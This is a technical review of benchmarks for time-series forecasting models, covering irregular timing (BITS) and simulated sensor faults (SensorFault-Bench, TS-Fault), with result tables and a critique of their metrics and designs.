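### Timestamps in a foundation model

MIRA (2025), a foundation model for medical series, uses actual times, whereas Chronos-2 only counts steps. Many Transformers mark position by rotating pairs of numbers in each unit's vector through an angle proportional to its position. The attention score between two units then depends on the difference between their angles, which is proportional to the number of positions between them. MIRA makes the angle proportional to the timestamp instead, so the score depends on the time between readings. It then uses a neural ODE to carry its hidden state forward to the requested time.

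### Results on eleven datasets

BITS, a September 2026 benchmark by Yan and colleagues, is the broadest test of these designs. It compares 16 models for irregular series, seven for regular series and three foundation models on 11 datasets. The researchers tuned each model's settings and averaged its error over three forecast horizons. The foundation models made zero-shot forecasts.

The table lists the datasets from most to least regularly timed. Irregularity is again the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. The other columns show the lowest MSE in each group of models, in hundredths. The continuous-time models (CRU, neural flows and *Graph Neural Flows for Unveiling Systemic Interactions Among Irregularly Sampled Time Series* (2024)) are among the 16 irregular-series models but also have their own column.

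| Dataset | Irregularity | Missing | Irregular-series | Regular | Continuous-time | Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTC (road vibration) | 0.000 | 0.1% | 0.381 (several) | 0.375 (several) | 0.381 | 0.379 |
| Pamap2 (body sensors) | 0.005 | 23% | 0.599 (TFMixer) | 0.553 (SRSNet) | 1.297 | 5.711 |
| EPA-Air (air quality) | 0.057 | 71% | 0.778 (ASTGI) | 0.672 (SRSNet) | 1.505 | 6.915 |
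| Seabirds (movement) | 0.283 | 0.1% | 0.022 (ASTGI) | 0.019 (SRSNet) | 0.114 | 0.038 |
| Human Activity | 0.396 | 75% | 0.363 (TFMixer) | 0.390 (DUET) | 0.897 | 9.425 |
| FNSPID (stock prices) | 0.606 | 0.1% | 0.300 (TiWeaver) | 0.539 (DUET) | 0.727 | 0.439 |
| CESNET (network traffic) | 0.637 | 0% | 2.156 (TiWeaver) | 2.276 (DUET) | 2.331 | 2.231 |
| PhysioNet | 0.640 | 86% | 0.468 (tPatchGNN) | 1.006 (Crossformer) | 0.996 | 8.740 |
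| USHCN (weather) | 0.999 | 78% | 50.48 (TFMixer) | 49.01 (DUET) | 57.26 | 73.85 |
| GDELT (news events) | 1.279 | 4% | 1.826 (ASTGI) | 1.894 (Crossformer) | 1.843 | 3.884 |
| ClusterTrace (computing) | 4.111 | 6% | 4.177 (ASTGI) | 4.269 (SRSNet) | 4.517 | 4.337 |

Regular forecasters had the lowest error on five of the 11 datasets, and models for irregular series had the lowest on the other six. The five include the four datasets with the most regular timing. The fifth is USHCN, where DUET leads by only 3% and BITS gives no error bars. This suggests that timestamps help mainly when the timing is irregular. Missing values alone don't seem to require them, because SRSNet, a regular forecaster, had the lowest error on the air-quality data, where 71% of values are missing.

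However, more irregular timing did not bring a larger benefit. The best irregular-series model beat the best regular one by 53% on PhysioNet and 44% on stock prices, but by only 2% on ClusterTrace, which has by far the most uneven timing. The irregularity in stock prices also poses little difficulty. Weekend closures alone give a market an irregularity of 0.57, close to the dataset's 0.606.

Errors often differed more within each group than between the groups. On stock prices, TiWeaver's error was 0.300, while ASTGI's was 1.069, which was twice DUET's. Of the regular models, only DUET and SRSNet were consistently competitive. On EPA-Air, PatchTST's error was 61% higher than SRSNet's, and DLinear's was more than four times as high as SRSNet's. How a model combines information over time and across channels therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it receives timestamps. This agrees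 with the small effect of gap lengths on the GRU's forecasts.

Continuous-time models did poorly in most of the comparisons. On six datasets, the best of them had 1.9 to 5.2 times the error of the best irregular-series model. The gap was small on GDELT, CESNET and ClusterTrace, and there was none on APTC. Yan and colleagues suggest that a few scattered readings may not be enough to estimate continuous change. These models were also slower to forecast, especially the graph version of neural flows.

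### The very large errors on sparse data

On PhysioNet, the MSE (×10⁻²) was 0.47 for tPatchGNN and 3.84 for PatchTST. The foundation models did much worse, at 8.7 for MIRA, 12.6 for Timer and 17.3 for Sundial. MIRA's result is surprising because its developers trained it on medical data and designed it for uneven timing.

Some of these errors are too large to reflect forecasting ability alone. BITS scales data to between 0 and 1 by default, so a constant forecast of 0.5 would have an MSE of at most 0.25 as long as the test values stay in that range. On Human Activity, where 75% of values are missing, Sundial's error was 29.6. A likely explanation is that the model treated placeholders for missing values as readings. The paper doesn't specify how it handled the gaps for models that need a complete grid.

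The results in *Mixing It Up* support this explanation. *Mixing It Up* gave the regular forecasters timestamps and masks as extra channels, and PatchTST's error on PhysioNet was 2.4 times tPatchGNN's, compared with 8.2 times in BITS. The two tests differ in other ways, but much of PatchTST's disadvantage in BITS may come from its inputs rather than its architecture.

MIRA did much better on datasets with few missing values. Its zero-shot error was within 4% of the best model's on CESNET and ClusterTrace, so uneven timing alone didn't prevent it from forecasting well.

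BITS has other limitations. On nine of the 11 datasets, the winning model was one that members of the BITS team had helped develop. These models include DUET, SRSNet, TFMixer, TiWeaver and ASTGI, and the team may know how to tune them better than older ones. Several datasets are also very small. For example, Pamap2 has two recordings and ClusterTrace has three. Some results look unstable. SRSNet's error on stock prices was 0.6 at 30 days, 15.5 at 180 days and 0.7 at 365 days.

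### Problems with earlier evaluations

Yan and colleagues criticise earlier studies for assigning whole series to training and test sets at random, because the training set can then contain data from after the test period. BITS splits eight datasets by time but keeps random splits for PhysioNet, USHCN and APTC because their series are too short to divide.

A model that receives absolute times could learn what happened on particular dates in the training set and seem to forecast it in the test set. This risk is small for PhysioNet, where each series covers 48 hours of a different patient's stay. It is greater for USHCN, because its 1,114 weather stations cover the same years, and a station in the training set may have recorded the same cold month as a neighbour in the test set.

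The researchers also object to unrealistic window lengths. Some studies used three hours of hospital data to forecast the next 45, although a three-hour window can't show a patient's daily cycle. BITS uses 24 hours of data to forecast the next one, six or twelve hours.

Papers also scale their data differently, so published errors can be compared safely only within one study. PatchTST's MSE on PhysioNet, for example, is 0.340 in the ReIMTS paper and 0.038 in BITS, largely because the two papers prepare the data differently.

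Another criticism is that a nearly flat forecast can have a low MSE. Suppose a series has a clean daily cycle and a model forecasts its shape perfectly but with a delay. By the earlier formula, the error is 2(1 − cos φ) times the variance, where φ is the delay in degrees of the cycle. A flat forecast at the mean has an error equal to the variance, so the delayed forecast scores worse than the flat one if the delay is more than 60 degrees, or four hours.

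Something similar may be happening on APTC. The errors of 22 of the 26 models are within 10% of the lowest, and most hardly change between 50 and 200 steps ahead. The models are probably all forecasting something close to the average.

BITS therefore adds measures of shape, such as dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches and compresses the time axis to align the forecast with the actual series before measuring the distance between them. In one USHCN example, Warpformer had a lower MSE than neural flows, but neural flows followed the rises and falls better and had a lower DTW distance. Overall, TiWeaver and ASTGI had the best average rank by MSE, while TFMixer came first by DTW.

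DTW, by contrast, penalizes a forecast only lightly for predicting the right peak at the wrong time, which would be a serious error for a hospital or a power grid. It should therefore supplement MSE rather than replace it, particularly when testing whether a model uses time correctly.

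## Tests of forecasters and remedies under simulated sensor faults

Researchers have tested most remedies on one kind of defect at a time, often using their own models. Two benchmarks from 2026 apply the same set of faults to many forecasters. Both teams conclude that accuracy on clean data poorly predicts accuracy under faults, but they measure very different increases in error. In the first benchmark, each model's most damaging fault raises its error by 6% to 91%. In the second, average error rises more than a hundredfold for 13 of the 21 models.

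### The design of SensorFault-Bench

Windmann and colleagues built SensorFault-Bench from four hourly datasets, with an input window of 96 hours. In two tasks, models forecast a single channel six hours ahead. They predict fine-particle pollution in Beijing from 12 channels in one task and a wind turbine's power from 65 in the other. In the remaining two tasks, models forecast every channel 96 hours ahead, using the seven channels of ETTh1 and the 862 road sensors of the traffic dataset.

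The benchmark applies eight faults, one at a time.

| Fault | Effect at full severity |
|---|---|
| Drift | adds 0.75 standard deviations to the whole window |
| Attenuation | moves every value 75% of the way to the training average |
| Noise | adds random errors of one standard deviation |
| Spike | adds 7.5 standard deviations to one reading |
| Time stretch | replays half the window at a fifth of its speed |
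| Time compression | replays half the window at ten times its speed, repeating the last value if the data run out |
| Stuck sensor | repeats one reading for almost the whole window |
| Missing data | fills a gap of half the window with the last reading before it |

Each test window gets a random severity between 0 and 1. The severity sets the strength of the fault and the number of affected channels, from one up to half of them, except that missing data always affects every channel. On ETTh1, for example, noise at severity 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.5 and affects two of the seven channels.

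The researchers choose each model's settings on clean data and add faults only to the test inputs. They test each model on 10,000 windows and report its clean MSE, its MSE under whichever of the eight faults harms it most, and the ratio of the second to the first. This worst-fault ratio is the model's highest degradation ratio.

### Clean accuracy and accuracy under faults

The table shows the clean MSE, the worst-fault MSE and, in brackets, their ratio. ModernTCN is a convolutional network. The naive forecaster repeats the latest value on the first two datasets and the previous day's values on the others.

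| Model | Beijing air | Wind turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.353 → 0.477 (1.35) | 0.389 → 0.514 (1.32) | 0.634 → 0.817 (1.29) | 1.270 → 1.537 (1.21) |
| DLinear | 0.329 → 0.536 (1.63) | 0.340 → 0.428 (1.26) | 0.438 → 0.548 (1.25) | 0.684 → 0.806 (1.18) |
| GRU | 0.281 → 0.352 (1.25) | 0.346 → 0.368 (1.06) | 0.664 → 0.707 (1.06) | 0.726 → 0.932 (1.28) |
| ModernTCN | 0.301 → 0.452 (1.50) | 0.336 → 0.397 (1.18) | 0.462 → 0.562 (1.22) | 0.575 → 0.728 (1.27) |
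| TSMixer | 0.359 → 0.414 (1.15) | 0.353 → 0.443 (1.26) | 0.475 → 0.555 (1.17) | 0.631 → 0.814 (1.29) |
| PatchTST | 0.338 → 0.465 (1.38) | 0.354 → 0.426 (1.20) | 0.431 → 0.566 (1.31) | 0.453 → 0.759 (1.68) |
| Chronos-2 | 0.349 → 0.429 (1.23) | 0.401 → 0.466 (1.16) | 0.496 → 0.718 (1.45) | 0.602 → 1.150 (1.91) |

The GRU had the lowest error on the Beijing data, both on clean inputs and under the worst fault. No other dataset had the same leader in both conditions. On traffic, PatchTST was clearly the most accurate on clean data, but ModernTCN did better under the worst fault. The same models led in all three training runs.

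Models that rank well on clean data still tend to rank well by worst-fault error, except on the Beijing data. The rank correlation between the two orderings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) is 0.71 for the turbine and traffic data, 0.64 for ETTh1 and 0.11 for Beijing. These figures are rough because they are based on only seven models per dataset.

The reversals matter more when faults are more frequent. On traffic, missing data was the worst fault for both PatchTST and ModernTCN, so the two can be compared directly. PatchTST has the lower average error unless missing data affects more than 80% of windows. For PatchTST and DLinear on ETTh1, the ranking changes when faults affect 28% of windows. Below these thresholds, the model with the better score on clean data is still the better choice, unless errors during a fault are especially harmful.

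The results also depend on how severe the faults are. In a second test, Windmann and colleagues made mild faults more common, which lowered the mean severity from one-half to one-third. The model with the lowest error on clean data then also had the lowest worst-fault error on three of the four datasets, though by only 0.001 on the turbine data.

Clean validation can be more misleading when researchers are choosing settings for a single architecture. On the Beijing data, a second training run of PatchTST had almost the same clean error as the first (0.333 against 0.338) but a worst-fault ratio of 3.46 instead of 1.38. The researchers then compared 14 configurations from that run, all with a validation loss within 3% of the best. The four that combined a width of 128 with a learning rate of 0.001 had an average ratio of 2.39, and spikes were the most harmful fault for them. The other ten averaged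 1.33. The two groups had nearly equal clean test errors (0.340 and 0.336), so distinguishing them required a test with faults.

### Why the worst fault depends on the target

Noise and other errors in the values harmed forecasts most on the Beijing and turbine data, while stuck or missing readings did more harm on ETTh1 and traffic. Because the datasets differ in many ways, Windmann and colleagues repeated the ETTh1 test with oil temperature as the only target. The worst fault changed from stuck or missing readings to noise or attenuation for all seven models in 96-hour forecasts and for six of them in six-hour forecasts. Changing only the horizon made much less difference.

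The naive forecaster's six-hour results suggest why. A forecast that repeats a past reading also repeats all of the noise in that reading. Under the benchmark's severity rule, this noise adds about 0.13 to the MSE on average, whichever channel is the target. That increase is small compared with the clean error of 0.465 for all seven channels, but it is six times the clean error of 0.021 for oil temperature. The measured error for oil temperature rose from 0.021 to 0.160, a ratio of 7.5.

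Repeating an old reading across a gap does little harm to forecasts of a slow variable such as oil temperature, but more to forecasts of channels that change quickly. With all seven channels as targets, missing data raised the naive forecaster's error from 0.465 to 0.764. Missing data is also more likely to rank as the worst fault in such tasks because it affects every channel, while the other faults affect at most half.

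### Chronos-2 and unflagged faults

Chronos-2, the only foundation model in the benchmark, had the highest worst-fault ratio on ETTh1 and traffic. Its ratios on the Beijing and turbine data were the second lowest, but its clean forecasts there were no better than repeating the latest value, with nearly the same error on the Beijing data and 3% higher error on the turbine data.

Stuck sensors caused the model's highest ratios. On the traffic dataset, its highest ratio was 1.91 for stuck or missing readings, 1.32 for timing faults and 1.12 for errors in the values. Windmann and colleagues suggest that a model that wasn't trained on the dataset has to judge from the input window alone whether a flat stretch is a fault or a real quiet period, but they haven't tested this explanation.

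The benchmark fills gaps with earlier readings and gives the models no mask, so it doesn't use Chronos-2's ability to accept missing values. In the *$t_0$* tests, which marked missing values for the model, error rose by only 11% when half the values were missing in blocks. Those tests used different data and a different error measure, so they don't show how much a mask would help in this benchmark. A mask also wouldn't flag stuck sensors.

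Foundation models are also vulnerable to input changes that, unlike ordinary sensor faults, are deliberately crafted to mislead them. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) reports that small changes of this kind can severely degrade forecasts or push them towards a chosen value.

### Remedies under the same faults

Windmann and colleagues also tested seven remedies on the five models they trained themselves, comparing each treated model with an untreated one of the same design. The table gives the average change in the worst-fault ratio, then in the worst-fault MSE. Each figure is the median of three training runs, and negative numbers are improvements. The RevIN averages leave out PatchTST, which already normalises each window.

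| Remedy | Beijing air | Wind turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −0.170 / −0.052 | −0.059 / −0.026 | 0.000 / −0.005 | +0.023 / −0.016 |
| Randomised training | −0.169 / −0.030 | −0.036 / −0.016 | −0.003 / +0.008 | +0.011 / −0.001 |
| Fault augmentation | −0.039 / −0.007 | −0.019 / −0.008 | −0.003 / +0.002 | −0.025 / −0.026 |
| Ensemble | +0.007 / −0.009 | −0.023 / −0.016 | −0.005 / −0.007 | −0.019 / −0.037 |
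| Randomised smoothing | −0.009 / 0.000 | +0.001 / +0.003 | 0.000 / 0.000 | −0.021 / +0.006 |
| Adaptive robust loss | −0.024 / −0.002 | +0.124 / +0.100 | 0.000 / +0.032 | −0.007 / +0.089 |
| RevIN | +0.053 / +0.025 | +0.110 / +0.037 | +0.124 / +0.010 | +0.274 / +0.077 |

Adversarial and randomised training helped most on the Beijing and turbine data, where most of the harm to forecasts comes from errors in the values. The largest gain in the first run was for DLinear on the Beijing data, where adversarial training lowered its ratio from 1.63 to 1.29 and its worst-fault error from 0.536 to 0.425, with almost no change in clean error. Randomised training did nearly as well for DLinear without the heavy computation needed to search for the most harmful change. An untreated GRU still had a lower worst-fault error, 0.352, so the choice of model affected this error more than the remedy did.

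On traffic data, adversarial training raised the average ratio in all three runs. It still lowered the average worst-fault error in two of those runs, because it also made the models more accurate on clean data.

Fault augmentation trained the models on seven other faults, such as gradual drift and bursts of lost packets. It lowered the average ratio on traffic data in every run, but only because PatchTST's ratio fell by 0.09 to 0.24. The average ratio of the other four models rose by about 0.01. PatchTST had the most room for improvement, since its ratio without augmentation was between 1.68 and 1.79.

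Ensembles reduced error most consistently. They lowered the average clean error on every dataset in every run, and the average worst-fault error in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and run. Worst-fault error typically fell by only 1% to 5%, and the ratio between the two errors changed little, so most of the benefit was better general accuracy.

RevIN raised the average ratio and the average worst-fault error on every dataset in every run. This fits the earlier argument that a persistent fault distorts the mean and standard deviation used to scale the forecast. But RevIN lowered clean error on ETTh1 and traffic, and it can be worth using despite a higher ratio. In the first run, it lowered the GRU's clean error on ETTh1 from 0.664 to 0.523 and its worst-fault error from 0.707 to 0.667. The ratio rose from 1.06 to 1.27 even though the forecasts were better both with and without the fault.

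The adaptive robust loss, which acts only on errors in the training targets, often made matters worse.

Choosing each remedy's settings on faulty validation data led to different settings in 18 of 28 searches. The overall pattern stayed much the same, but fault augmentation became more effective. In the first run, it reduced the ratio by an average of 0.090 instead of 0.039 on the Beijing data, and by 0.065 instead of 0.025 on the traffic data.

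### TS-Fault and its very large errors

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, tested 21 forecasters on four electricity-transformer datasets, a weather dataset and the records of 321 electricity customers. The models forecast 96 steps from the previous 336. They simulated four types of fault, called modes, each with five difficulty levels. Every combination of dataset, mode and level has 20 pairs of clean and faulty windows.

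The faults are placed using a score, rather than at random. The score favours stretches that are close to a change in the series, are close to the peaks and troughs of its main cycle, vary rapidly, or strongly influence a reference model's forecast. The target is always the clean future values.

The table describes the four modes and gives the median increase in MSE for four of the forecasters.

| Mode | Change to the input | LSTM | Last value | TimeMixer | TimesFM |
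|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | a brief event, displaced or stretched in time | 0% | 0% | 7% | 8% |
| Broken dependency | a shared event with the wrong delay, strength or sign in some channels | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Regime change | a new trend, cycle and noise level, with blocks of missing values near the switch | 9% | 27,400% | 38,900% | 87,200% |
| Cascade | a sensor fault whose error spreads to other channels and causes gaps there | 8% | 2,100% | 2,800% | 10,200% |

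Nearly all the damage comes from the regime-change and cascade modes, which make the input look as if it came from a different process. The researchers count 884 cases in which a model's error rose at least tenfold, all in these two modes.

The next table gives each model's average results over all four modes. The degradation ratio is the average of the ratios for the individual datasets. TCN is an older convolutional network.

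| Model | Clean MSE | Faulty MSE | Degradation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 |
| GRU | 0.680 | 0.775 | 1.14 |
| TCN | 0.874 | 7.39 | 7.9 |
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.6 | 55 |
| Last value | 1.238 | 129.5 | 106 |
| DLinear | 0.562 | 66.9 | 197 |
| PatchTST | 0.551 | 86.6 | 263 |
| TimeMixer | 0.590 | 90.1 | 264 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.2 | 272 |
| Moirai | 0.682 | 153.1 | 366 |
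| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 513 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that accurate models tend to be fragile, and foundation models most of all. They base this on a rank correlation of −0.54 between clean accuracy and robustness. By MSE on clean data, TimesFM ranked second, Chronos 11th and Moirai 13th, although they describe foundation models as the most accurate on clean data.

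### How ratios penalise accurate models

If a fault adds an amount A to a model's clean error E, the degradation ratio is 1 + A/E. Suppose a fault adds 0.2 to the errors of two models with clean errors of 0.4 and 0.8. Their ratios are 1.5 and 1.25, respectively. The more accurate model looks more fragile, although both errors rose by the same amount and its forecasts are still better.

This effect is very strong in TS-Fault. On the electricity data, the ratio of error under faults to clean error was 2,090 for TimesFM and 85 for the last-value forecast. TimesFM's error under faults was only 25% higher than the last-value forecast's (214 against 171), but its clean error was about one-twentieth as large (0.10 against 2.0). This one dataset accounts for 63% of TimesFM's average ratio. TimeMixer's average ratio is 2.5 times that of the last-value forecast, yet its average error under faults is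 30% lower.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a small error on clean data inflates the ratio, so they rank robustness by the median percentage increase in error. But half of the 120 combinations come from the shock and broken-dependency modes, which do almost no damage, so the median falls at the boundary between mild and severe faults. The last-value forecast ranks fourth for robustness, even though its average error rises to more than 100 times its clean value.

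The negative relation disappears if the models are ranked by their average error under faults. The rank correlation with clean error is then 0.05, so a model's clean score provides almost no information about its average error under these faults. N-BEATS, the most accurate model on clean data, has the fourth-lowest error under faults. Clean accuracy is a good guide to performance under the two mild modes, shocks (correlation 0.93) and broken dependencies (0.95), but not under regime changes (0.03) or cascades (0.06).

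SensorFault-Bench shows a similar pattern. On three of its four datasets, models with lower clean errors tended to have higher worst-fault ratios. On all four, they tended to have lower worst-fault errors, though only slightly on the Beijing data. A remedy or model with a low ratio is useful only if its absolute error is also acceptable.

*Quantifying Robustness* (2025), an earlier benchmark from the SensorFault-Bench group, summarizes robustness by multiplying the scores for individual faults, so a complete failure on one lowers the total sharply. A single number still can't separate accuracy from sensitivity to faults, so SensorFault-Bench reports three numbers.

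### A new regime in the input and the old one in the target

The foundation models also had the largest absolute increases in error, so the ratio doesn't explain everything. The design of the regime-change mode matters at least as much, because it gives the later part of the input a new trend, level and cycle but scores the forecast against a future in which the old regime continues.

Suppose a series has long stayed near 0 and then rises to 10 over the last part of the window. If the rise is a sensor fault, the true future is near 0, so a forecast of 10 has a squared error of about 100 and a forecast of 0 has almost none. If the process has changed and stays at 10, the errors are reversed. The window can be identical in both cases, but TS-Fault tests only faults. It therefore penalises models for following recent data, which is often the right response to a real change.

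The last-value forecast's errors show how large the false changes are. This forecast has no learned patterns that a fault could disrupt, yet its average MSE rises to 129.5. Since the two mild modes hardly affect it, its average MSE in the regime-change and cascade modes must be about 258. If the data are standardised, as the clean errors suggest, the typical error in those two modes is about 16 standard deviations. The same calculation gives about 5 standard deviations at the mildest difficulty level and 24 at the most severe.

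TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai had errors 18% to 28% higher than the last-value forecast. This may be because they continued the false trend, while the last-value forecast only repeated its latest level. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models rely on patterns learned in pretraining and can't recover when a fault changes those patterns. That can't explain most of the error, because the last-value forecast learned no such patterns and its errors were still more than three-quarters as large.

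The cascade mode has a related inconsistency. Zhao and colleagues say the first sensor's fault changes the true state of other parts of the system, for example when a controller acts on a false reading. The system's future would then change too, but the benchmark still scores forecasts against the original future. Windmann and colleagues left out process changes and cascading failures for this reason. Scoring them properly would require a simulator to calculate the altered future.

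### What the stability of recurrent models shows

Faults that raised most other models' errors more than a hundredfold barely affected the LSTM and GRU. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to smoothing in the two models' hidden states, which dilutes the fault. But dilution alone would only reduce the added error by a constant factor, so it would still grow with severity. From the mildest to the most severe level, the average MSE rose from 12.2 to 283.6 for the last-value forecast, but only from 0.77 to 0.79 for the LSTM.

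Saturation is a more likely explanation. Each number in an LSTM's hidden state stays between −1 and 1, however extreme the input, so a linear layer can only turn that state into forecasts within a fixed range. After training on normal data, that range probably lies close to normal values, where TS-Fault's targets always are. DLinear has no such limit because its forecast grows in proportion to its input. PatchTST and iTransformer use the input window's mean and standard deviation to return their forecasts to the original scale, so they also follow a false change of level.

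This stability would help during a sensor fault, but an LSTM whose output can't move far from the training range would fail badly after a real change, such as electricity demand settling at a much higher level. Always forecasting the training average would give a ratio of exactly 1, because the forecast wouldn't depend on the input, and would beat every model in TS-Fault on that measure. The benchmark doesn't include this baseline, which would show how much of the LSTM's robustness comes from not responding to its input.

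Insensitivity explains only part of the recurrent models' results. In SensorFault-Bench, the GRU had a low ratio and a poor clean score on ETTh1, but it was the most accurate model on the Beijing data both with and without faults. On traffic, it had the highest clean error of the trained models and an unremarkable ratio. Recurrent networks can therefore be both accurate and robust on some tasks, but not reliably.

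The training setup may also have affected the TS-Fault results. All the trained neural models used the same learning rate and at most ten passes through the data, while Windmann and colleagues tried up to 40 settings for each model and allowed up to 200 passes. The TS-Fault team thinks more tuning is unlikely to change the main pattern but hasn't tested this.

### Why the two benchmarks differ

The results of TS-Fault and SensorFault-Bench are closer than their headline figures suggest. Both show moderate damage when a fault doesn't create a false change in the process. In TS-Fault's two mild modes, no model's median error rose by more than 18%. SensorFault-Bench's worst-fault ratios, which describe only the most harmful of eight faults, were mostly between 1.1 and 1.5.

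The ranking of forecasters on clean data changed less under TS-Fault's mild modes than in SensorFault-Bench, probably because the faults in those modes are brief. The last-value forecast had a median increase in error of zero in both modes, so the faults usually left the final reading intact. In SensorFault-Bench, noise, drift and attenuation cover the whole window, including the latest readings, which matter most to a short forecast.

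The size of the faults explains much of the remaining difference. SensorFault-Bench limits drift to 0.75 standard deviations, while TS-Fault's false regimes can move the latest reading by more than 20. Many systems would catch shifts that large with a simple range check before they reached the forecaster. Neither benchmark includes such a check, so TS-Fault in particular may greatly overstate the damage in a system that has one.

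Both benchmarks suggest that foundation models are sensitive to some faults, but they tested different models under different conditions. TS-Fault used Chronos, and its highest errors came from false changes in the process. The other benchmark used Chronos-2, which had its highest ratios with stuck sensors. Neither result shows that pretraining itself causes fragility, because neither team compared a pretrained model with the same architecture fitted from scratch to the same data.

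### From simulated faults to deployment

Neither benchmark estimates how often each fault occurs. The same severity can also mean different things for different sensors, because an error of half a standard deviation might be routine for a cheap humidity sensor but a serious failure for a power meter. A low ratio shows only that a model tolerates the simulated faults at the chosen strengths.

Real faults can also occur together. After a power cut, for example, a sensor might return with an offset and a wrong clock while its neighbours are still offline. SensorFault-Bench applies one fault at a time. TS-Fault's modes each combine several effects, and its operators can be chained, but Zhao and colleagues leave tests of such combinations to future work.

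Both benchmarks score forecasts against clean future readings. This is the right way to measure accuracy, but a plant operator may not have clean readings, because the sensor that corrupts the input often also supplies the readings used to check the forecast. Forecasts can also change what happens next, for example when a controller reduces heating because the forecast is for a warm afternoon. Replaying a recorded series can't reproduce this feedback.

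An average MSE also doesn't show when or where errors occur. Slightly worse forecasts for every sensor can produce the same average as a completely wrong forecast for the one sensor that triggers an alarm. Windmann and colleagues therefore recommend checking errors by channel and by forecast step, and setting limits based on the consequences of a wrong forecast.

They also call for tests on recorded faults from the system in question. Such a study could compare how models rank under simulated faults with how they rank during real outages and sensor failures. Zhao and colleagues also constructed their faults instead of taking them from incident logs, and they leave large-scale field validation to future work.
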